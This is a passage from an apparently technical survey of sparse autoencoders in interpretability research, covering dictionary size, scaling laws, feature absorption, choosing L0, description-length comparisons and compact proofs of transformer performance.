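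The share of dead features can also be a misleading guide to size. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, trained six dictionaries on the same 50,000 vectors. From the smallest dictionary (2,048 features) to the largest (65,536), the share of features in use fell from 73% to 14%, while the number in use rose from 1,497 to 9,228. The researchers chose the smallest dictionary, but choosing by the number of features in use would have selected the largest.

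Researchers also check downstream loss, or how badly the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Another common benchmark, sparse probing, tests whether a handful of features is enough to classify text, for example by language. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) averages the results over 113 such tasks. These measures can conflict. When Gao and colleagues raised L0 in SAEs for GPT-2 small, probing results improved up to a point, but simple text patterns explained the features less well.

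### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the error falls as the dictionary, the SAE's list of features, grows. Gao and colleagues published an influential one in 2024. They first trained each SAE to the lowest error that a given amount of compute allowed, but called this method "arguably unprincipled". Researchers want an SAE for its features, not its reconstructions, and a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, reaching that point took about 57% more tokens each time the dictionary doubled. Each token also takes roughly twice as much compute to process, so the total compute roughly triples.

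With n for the dictionary size and k for the number of active features, their law for GPT-4 is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. With 32 active features, the formula reduces to about

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,000 features, 0.36 for a million and 0.30 for 16 million, the largest dictionary trained. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features. The second term, the irreducible loss, does not depend on the number of features, so by this formula a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however large the dictionary became.

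Two studies from 2026 have refined this law. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with L0 fixed at 32. They varied the dictionary size, the length of training and the number of distinct activations in the training data. Their law is

explained variance = 0.760 − A × D^(−0.486) − B × N^(−0.477)

where D is the dictionary size, A and B are constants, and N is the amount of training data, with repeated data counted at a discount. The ceiling of 0.760 leaves 24% unexplained, close to the 20% for GPT-4 at the same L0. Both figures are extrapolations. The best SAE that Koriagin and colleagues actually trained explained 72%.

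Koriagin and colleagues used AIC to decide whether the discount on repeated data should depend on D, not to choose a dictionary size. The version with the dependence scored 77 points better. AIC suits this task much better than it suits the SAE itself, because 96 training runs are a fixed sample with some scatter. To decide how much distinct data an SAE needs, they instead set a tolerance and took the smallest amount that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. For the largest dictionary in their medium-length runs, this was 80 million activations. It rose to 160 million when they halved the tolerance and fell to 40 million when they doubled it.

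*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that no single law holds throughout a network. It fits the formula of Gao and colleagues separately to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied widely between layers and was small in many middle ones, so a size that works well at one layer may be a poor choice at another.

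### Why some error remains

Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible loss. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs cannot capture. Part of an activation may have no short description as a sum of features, even though a trained network has no random noise.

Engels and colleagues call the part of the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". They divide it into linear error, which their linear map predicts from the activations, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so almost all the improvement came from a fall in linear error. The linear error therefore probably contains the features that a larger SAE would learn. Consistent with this, a new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target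 less well than one trained on the linear error, and its features were harder to interpret.

Both parts of the error increased the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part does harm too. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error very slightly by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths, and reduced it more by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers. Methods other than a larger dictionary may therefore explain some of what an SAE leaves out.

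Curvature is one possible cause of the remaining error. If activations lie on a curved surface, an SAE with few active features has to approximate it with flat pieces, which leaves some error. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the largest SAEs' error, and the number of dimensions alone for 23%. The number of dimensions mattered much more for how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew.

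The evidence from real models is more limited. Zaher and colleagues could estimate an irreducible loss at only six layers of Gemma 2, though within each model this loss was higher at layers with more curvature and more dimensions. They do not claim that the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE also changes the features that a smaller one found. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. Anthropic reported an early example, in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

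Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because more specific features represent them. Suppose an SAE has a feature for US cities and another for New York. If both activate on "New York", the sparsity penalty adds 2λ to the training loss. If the direction for New York also includes what US cities have in common, the New York feature can represent the input alone, and the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favours an SAE whose feature for US cities does not activate on New York. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for US cities "except for New York and Los Angeles".

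Absorption makes the residual a poor measure of what the explanation leaves out. The reconstruction is as good as before, but the label "US cities" now leads to false predictions. Koriagin and colleagues found that, in SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 features, more varied training data reduced reconstruction error but slightly increased absorption.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature for saying "during" that activated on all twelve. Every feature they found activated on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. The test was small, and the model itself may have no general representation of saying "during". Still, a researcher who wants one part with that meaning has to combine several features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues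 note that a smaller dictionary might help but would capture less of the computation.

### Setting L0

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring those with less error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this can favour the wrong features. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many features correctly, but with an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture of known features.

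The mixtures arise because some features tend to occur together. Suppose "doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same text, but the SAE may use only one feature at a time. Adding a little of "doctor" to the direction for "hospital" then reduces the average error. In the experiment with an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed features had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher who relied on the usual plot would have rejected the SAE with the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

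Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test for choosing L0, the average number of features active per token. SAE features that mix the same correct features point in similar directions, so the average similarity between pairs of SAE features should be lowest near the right L0. This held in the artificial data. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. Many SAEs in use have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

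The test is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. At one layer of Gemma-2-2b, similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values above 200. At another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. The argument also assumes that activations are sums of separate directions.

### Whether a right size exists

If networks had a fixed set of features, a large enough dictionary might contain them all, and researchers would not need a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for such a set in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further.

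"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features between SAEs, a method called stitching. The eight SAEs, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, had between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes lowered the reconstruction error, which meant that the feature contained information the smaller SAE lacked. In other cases the error rose because the SAE now represented the same thing twice. Features of this second kind could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE.

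Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 features. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. So the smaller SAE was missing some content entirely, and many of the larger SAE's extra features divided up content that the smaller one already covered.

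To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

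Sparsity helps to explain why large SAEs learn such combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE has a lower L0 and the same error, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately. The example also complicates the search for a correct L0, which is 2 if the features are colours and shapes and 1 if they are combinations.

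Leask and colleagues conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They experimented on two language models and did not test SAEs with millions of features. A different method might still find canonical features, but their results give little reason to expect that larger SAEs of the same kind will.

### Features that form manifolds

The number of features in an SAE may also be a poor measure of how many concepts it has found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as an allocation problem in which each additional feature goes wherever it reduces the loss most. If every concept is either present or absent, each needs one feature, and the SAE learns the most common concepts first. Doubling the number of features then doubles the number of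 concepts found.

Some concepts may instead form a manifold, a continuous shape such as a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a few broad features or with dozens of narrow ones, and each extra feature reduces the loss a little. If the circle is common, adding another feature to it may reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept that the SAE has not yet learned.

Suppose the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

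N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many features would find only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether SAEs for real models use thousands of features to cover manifolds, and some of their evidence suggests that the SAEs do not. In tests on artificial spheres, SAEs kept adding features when every point had the same strength, but stopped at about two features per dimension when the strength varied, which is more realistic. If SAEs for language models were covering manifolds with thousands of features, many of those features should point in nearly the same direction, but Michaud and colleagues found few such features in SAEs for Gemma 2.

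### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't require choosing a single size, because it trains at several nested widths at once (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, for instance, the first 4,096 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so do the first 16,384 and the full dictionary. The early features tend to be broad and the later ones specific.

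A Matryoshka loss should reduce absorption. If the first level has a feature for US cities but none for New York, the general feature has to activate on New York to keep that level's error low. Google used this loss for Gemma Scope 2, and McDougall and colleagues write that it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

However, nesting can make features less reproducible. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M several times from different random starting points and scored how well the resulting features matched. With an L0 of 32, Matryoshka SAEs, whose features are nested, scored 0.71 for consistency, compared with 0.83 for BatchTopK, a standard design. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 90% and 91% respectively.

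A nested dictionary lets a reader choose the level of detail after training, but only from the levels that its designers set. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* uses narrower inner levels than the original work in order to study the most frequent features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release still includes a range of widths and L0 values for four layers of each model.

### What the choice of size optimises

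The table gives the best SAEs from Koriagin and colleagues' longest training runs. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the gain in explained variance over the row above, in percentage points, divided by the number of features added.

| Dictionary size | Explained variance | Gain per 1,000 added features |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | – |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 0.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 0.07 |
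| 128,000 | 72.0% | 0.03 |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the gain in explained variance per feature by more than half, but the curve has no bend to mark a natural stopping point. Choosing 64,000 features makes sense if the minimum gain required from a thousand more features is between 0.03 and 0.07 points of variance. Researchers seldom state such a minimum. If they train the largest dictionary they can afford, the minimum depends on the price of computing, and larger explanations become acceptable as computing gets cheaper, even though they are no easier to understand.

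A plot of error against L0 also leaves out the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 128,000 features has eight times as many features to label and check as one of 16,000. Description length is one way to account for the whole dictionary.

The level of detail remains a matter of judgement. A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises harmful requests may need one broad feature, while someone studying what the model knows about individual cities needs many narrow ones. Comparing reconstruction error does not show which dictionary is better, but either researcher can check whether a finding depends on the size they chose. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* used 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20, then varied both, and its main results held.

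## Sparse autoencoders judged by description length

Choosing SAEs by reconstruction error and L0 alone favours enormous dictionaries with very few active features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed instead comparing SAEs by the length of the message needed to communicate a network's activations to within some tolerance. The message contains the decoder, sent once, and the strengths of the active features for each token. Both count towards the length, as in any two-part code.

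The method has five steps:

1. Choose the tolerance. It can apply to the SAE's squared error or to the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the activations.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, and keep those that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely, and stop before the loss exceeds the tolerance. This gives the number of bits per strength.
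4. Calculate the entropy of each feature, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over its rounded strengths, including zero. Then add up the entropies.
5. Select the SAE with the smallest sum, the MDL-SAE.

The entropy is the average number of bits it takes to send a feature's strength. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with 32 equally likely strengths when active, has an entropy of 0.13 bits per token. If it were active on half of all tokens, its entropy would be 3.5 bits per token.

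### Independent additivity

Step 4 treats every feature separately, although a sender could often save bits by exploiting which features occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues deliberately rule this out by requiring independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, the words "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader would have to learn how the features interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs.

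A more flexible decoder might shorten the message, but each feature's effect could then depend on all the others. The goal is therefore the shortest description that people can read, which may not be the shortest overall.

An ordinary SAE represents activations as sums of fixed directions, but the meanings of its labels may not add up in the same way. For example, an SAE could represent a fake gun perfectly as the sum of a "fake" feature and a "gun" feature, even though a fake gun is not a kind of gun.

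### Dots, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They set a tolerance of 0.0150 for the mean squared error and found that about 5 bits per strength were enough. They then compared SAEs with the same error but different dictionary sizes.

Narrow SAEs with a high L0 gave long messages because the sender had to transmit many feature strengths. Their features were dots or small fragments of digits. With wide SAEs that had a low L0, the sender had few strengths to transmit, but identifying the active features in a long list took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest message came from an SAE between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

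This is encouraging, because nothing in the calculation refers to strokes. But the researchers judged the features by eye, and digits are an easy case, since people draw them in strokes. They also noticed, but did not test systematically, that the message began to lengthen at about the dictionary size where dead features became more common. If this held for language models, the share of dead features could be used in place of the full calculation, with less computation.

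### The figures for GPT-2

For language models, Ayonrinde and colleagues give rough estimates instead of an experiment. If an SAE has D features and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the sender has to give each active feature's strength and its place in the list. A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, the result is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

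They also consider a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation, like the useless SAE that Gao and colleagues described. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so the dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ features. Picking one takes 1,999 bits and its strength takes 7, so the formula gives 2,006 bits in total. The paper reports 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. When a reader asked about this figure, the researchers confirmed that they had multiplied the two numbers, and noted that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs.

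| Code | Bits per token | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65 active features | 1,405 | 7% |
| Activations sent directly | 5,376 | none beyond rounding |
| One feature per activation, as published | 13,993 | none beyond rounding |
| One feature per activation, by the formula | 2,006 | none beyond rounding |

The SAE still has the shortest code, but its advantage over the one-feature code falls from a factor of 10 to 1.4. The one-feature code also becomes much shorter than the direct code. It is so short only because the estimate leaves out the dictionary, which would have about 10⁶⁰² entries.

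The figure for the SAE is an upper bound, partly because it includes bits for the order of the 65 active features, which is irrelevant. An enumerative code would save log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, and shorten the message to 1,103 bits.

### What the residual would cost

The comparison in the table is uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the other codes lose almost none. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, adds the bits the sender would need to send to restore the missing 7%.

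If the activations and the residual are Gaussian, with their variance spread equally over the 768 entries, a residual with 7% of the activation's variance takes ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, fewer bits per entry to send at the same precision. Sending the residual instead of the activation therefore saves 1,473 bits in total.

| Message | Bits for features | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
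| Activations sent directly | 0 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| SAE and its residual | 1,405 | 3,903 | 5,308 |

If nothing may be lost, the SAE hardly compresses the activations. Sending the features takes 1,405 bits and shortens the code for the residual by 1,473 bits, so the whole message is 68 bits shorter, or about 1%. With the enumerative code, it is 370 bits shorter, or 7%.

Most of the apparent compression, from 5,376 bits to 1,405, thus comes from the tolerance, which lets the sender drop 3,903 bits of residual. A sender without an SAE could use the same tolerance. For Gaussian activations, the same formula as before again gives 1,473 bits for the shortest possible code with a 7% loss. At equal loss, the SAE's 1,405 bits should therefore be compared with about 1,473, not 5,376.

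Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which could change these numbers a lot. If 100 directions held nearly all the variance and the SAE reduced each of them to 7%, it would save only 192 bits on the residual, far fewer than the features take to encode. The tolerance would also matter under other assumptions. In the equal-variance case, each halving of the permitted loss adds half a bit per entry, or 384 bits per token.

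An SAE that barely shortens the full message may still be a good explanation, because total length does not measure which bits are readable. A reader may prefer 1,405 bits about meaningful features plus 3,903 bits of residual to 5,376 bits of raw activations.

### When splitting a feature shortens the code

Large SAEs often split a broad feature into narrow ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to ask when this is worthwhile. In it, two properties, A and B, are each present or absent. An SAE can have one feature for A and one for B, and activate both when both properties are present. Or it can have three features, only one of which can be active at a time: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for A and B together.

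Write p for the frequency of each property, q for the frequency with which they coincide, and H(p) for the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability p. Two features take 2H(p) bits, and three take 2H(p − q) + H(q). Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well. With p = 10%, the results are:

| A and B coincide in | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
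|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

In both rows, L0 is lower with three features, so a researcher who minimises L0 will always split. Splitting shortens the description only if the combination is common enough. In this example, it must occur in more than about 2.5% of inputs, whereas independent properties would occur together in 1%.

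The two versions contain the same information, so a sender who could encode all the features jointly would need the same number of bits for either. When A and B coincide in 5% of inputs, that number is 0.848. One version is preferred over the other because independent additivity requires the sender to encode each feature separately.

The calculation also omits the bits needed to describe the extra direction in the dictionary. At 7 bits for each of 768 entries, the third feature takes 5,376 bits to state. It saves 0.079 bits per token, so it shortens the total description only after about 68,000 tokens.

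### Animals and birds

Hierarchies are a second case in which minimising L0 and minimising description length lead to different features. Every bird is an animal, but an SAE that minimises L0 will learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a tree. The sender first states whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. L0 rises because a bird now activates two features, but the message is never longer than before.

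The gain from using a tree can be tiny. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, the separate features take 0.573 bits per input and the tree takes 0.569.

The tree also requires a different kind of SAE. If an ordinary SAE keeps "animal" active for birds and the sender encodes the two features independently, the message takes 0.755 bits, more than either alternative. Judging ordinary SAEs by description length would therefore still favor feature absorption, in which the general feature stays off whenever a specific one is active. To remove that incentive, researchers have to build the hierarchy into the code as well.

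### Equally sparse readings with different meanings

In the earlier example with three feature directions, the activation (3.1, 3.9) had two exact descriptions with the same L0. One used the first and second features at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, and the other used the first and third at 0.175 and 4.875. If the second and third features have different labels, the activation has two different explanations. A quick search of a Gemma 2 SAE with about 16,000 features found an approximate case, in which one explanation was entirely about symbols and the other was about expressing inability.

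Description length can usually break the tie, because common strengths have shorter codes than rare ones. Suppose the first feature, when active, has a strength near 3.1 a quarter of the time and near 0.175 one time in 64, and the other two strengths are as common as each other. The reading with 3.1 is then four bits shorter.

The weakness of this solution is that description length can only distinguish the two readings once the frequencies are fixed, and those frequencies come from the SAE's own encoder. A different encoder with the same dictionary might regularly produce the other reading, which would make 0.175 a common strength and reverse the result.

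### Blocks of directions

Some concepts, such as the orientation of a curve, vary continuously, and an SAE covers each one with many narrow features. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026) replace single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together, so one block can represent the whole range of orientations. They call these models block-sparse featurizers, and an SAE is the special case in which each block has dimension 1.

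To compare block sizes on DINOv3, an image model, they calculate a description length with four terms:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(strengths) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks from G, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. Blocks make the first term much smaller. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the 48 active directions out of 24,576 in an SAE with the same directions takes about 497 bits.

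Ayonrinde and colleagues discard any SAE whose error exceeds the tolerance. The residual term of Fel and colleagues improves on this by keeping such an SAE in the comparison and adding about ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits to the message for each direction of the residual, where v is the variance left in that direction and δ is the tolerated error.

They also rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely to measure how much error is acceptable for different tasks, using simple classifiers. Accuracy at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the loss reached about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10%. These measurements are a better basis for setting a tolerance than an arbitrary number. However, rounding spreads its errors over all directions, while an SAE's residual has structure, so an SAE that lost 20% of the variance in just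 the directions a task uses could do more damage than rounding.

At the 20% tolerance, the version of the method with perpendicular directions inside each block gave its shortest messages with blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. The best block size differed for other versions, and for one it was between 1 and 3 dimensions, so an ordinary SAE was sometimes as good a choice. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that they tested only a coarse grid of sizes, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular dimension. That advantage persisted at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

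### A charge for every feature in use

The usual sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active on each input, not on how many the SAE uses overall. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, study a training objective that penalises both. They call each dictionary entry an atom and minimise

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all strengths) + λ₂ × (sum of each atom's highest strength)

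The three terms are interpreted as the parts of a description length that describe the residual, the strengths and the dictionary. Each atom adds to the dictionary term only once, however many inputs use it.

The last term mainly removes rare atoms. Let η be the largest overlap, on any input, between an atom's direction and what the other atoms leave unexplained. If the atom has the same strength on m inputs, removing it is certain to improve the objective when

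λ₁ + λ₂/m > 2η

Zhao and colleagues set the weights to λ₁ = 1.31 and λ₂ = 1, so the left side is 2.31 for an atom that appears once and 1.311 for one that appears a thousand times. They regard rare atoms as spurious patterns, probably due to noise. That is reasonable for photographs, but a network has no noise, and a rare feature may be part of a computation that matters on unusual inputs.

They offer a formula for the weights so that researchers don't have to search for them. The formula assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which has no counterpart in a fixed network. The derivation also leads to half the squared error plus the two penalties. The final objective uses the full squared error, so the weights should have doubled, but they stayed the same. A grid search found a best λ₁ of 1.33, close to the predicted 1.31, but the missing factor of two makes this agreement weak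 support for the derivation.

On small patches of photographs, the method used fewer atoms than an SAE (19 against 61) and had a slightly lower error (0.099 against 0.104). An earlier paper, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), argues that the total description is also shorter because there are fewer atoms. This follows only if the strengths and the residual don't need more bits as a result. The experiments measured reconstruction and performance on tasks, but not whether the atoms had recognisable meanings.

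### Short codes that mix concepts

A short, accurate code can still be hard to interpret. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this problem with artificial activations whose true concepts are known. They score a feature's mixing as 1 minus its largest squared cosine with any true concept. A feature that matches one concept scores 0, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

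Forbidding mixtures only removes options, so it can't improve the best combination of L0 and error, or reduce the minimum number of bits. Mencattini and colleagues also work out when mixtures are strictly better. With three concepts and an SAE that has room for two features, both of which may be active, merging concept i into the feature for concept j lowers the error if i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j.

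The two concepts need not be correlated. If i appears in 60% of all inputs, independently of j, it also appears in 60% of the inputs that contain j, and the merged feature gives a lower error. Minimizing description length would not prevent this, because the merged feature reduces the error without lengthening the message.

These results assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, and features that are simple sums of those concepts. Mencattini and colleagues present the results as principles, not as exact predictions for real SAEs. Their examples also depend on a dictionary too small for all the concepts, and nobody knows how many concepts a language model has.

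They also checked whether common measures of interpretability behave as a measure of mixing should. They compared pairs of SAEs for Gemma in which one SAE had both a lower L0 and a lower error. The theory suggests that this SAE should be more mixed, but an automated score for feature labels ranked 89% of the pairs the other way. This does not prove that the score is bad, because the theorem concerns the least mixing possible at a given L0 and error, and these SAEs were not trained to minimise mixing.

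### The dictionary and the tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the length of the dictionary as negligible, because the sender transmits it only once but transmits the feature strengths for every token. Whether this is right depends on the number of tokens. The dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 × 768 entries and takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per entry. That is 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, but 1,344 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, which is almost as many as it takes to send each token's features.

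The size of the dictionary always matters to a human reader. Doubling it to 50,000 features adds one bit for each active feature, or 65 bits per token, which lengthens the message by less than 5%, but someone then has to label and check twice as many features. Fel and colleagues include the dictionary in their description length, but they divide its length by the number of tokens, so its contribution also becomes negligible with enough text.

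The tolerance is a harder problem, because it can decide which SAE wins. Suppose two SAEs can each send their strengths at different precisions, with these results:

| Variance lost | Bits per token, SAE P | Bits per token, SAE Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,600 |

P is better if we accept a loss of 10%, and Q is better if we accept only 5%, so their curves of message length against loss cross somewhere in between. The researchers who proposed the MDL-SAE expected such crossings when every strength has the same precision, but said they had not tested this rigorously. If the curves of real SAEs do cross, the SAE that gives the shortest rough description of the activations may not give the shortest detailed one. A researcher can check by calculating message lengths at several tolerances and seeing whether the same SAE gives the shortest message each time.

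## Proof length and surprise: when is an explanation finished?

Comparing SAEs by message length does not show which tolerance is right. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to prove something about the network. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. Wherever the explanation has a gap, they have to assume the worst case, which weakens what they can prove.

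*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights, which returns a number b, with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the model's true accuracy is at least b. The proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and it corresponds to the size of an explanation. The gap between b and the true accuracy corresponds to the misfit.

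### From brute force to short proofs

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

To find proofs between these extremes, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. Each model has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number and copies what it attends to. The largest number gets the most attention, so the model outputs it.

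This knowledge reduces the number of inputs to check. Suppose an input ends in 12 and its largest number is 60. If the model answers correctly when the other two places both hold 5, and also when they both hold 20, then it must also answer correctly when they hold one 5 and one 20, because attention computes a weighted average. This is true apart from small effects of position, which the proof has to allow for. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

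Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations miss. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
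| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column shows how many values are still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88%. Shortening the proof further is much less rewarding, since the sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one but guarantees an accuracy another 25 points lower.

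Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Overall, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because they were also shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for models that the approximation fitted better. For one kind, the quality of the approximation accounted for 41% of the variation between models. A weak guarantee is therefore evidence of a poor explanation only if proofs of similar length give stronger ones.

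Proof length can also show where understanding is missing. Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to check the step in which the model copies a number, and they suspect this is because they do not know how the weights implement the copying.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers found by any other method, but the grade consists of two numbers in different units. The method does not determine whether 25 points of guaranteed accuracy justify 32 million operations, so a researcher still has to choose a penalty or a tolerance.

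### Why small errors ruin the bound

A proof is like the harshest possible ablation test, because it has to cover the worst combination of ablations even if that combination never occurs. The optimiser that Bushnaq and colleagues used to search for damaging ablations could have missed that combination.

Suppose a layer adds up 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern in the signs. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about 1. A researcher who cannot show that they cancel has to allow for a total as large as 10. If a second layer adds up 100 such totals, the worst case is 100 times the typical total.

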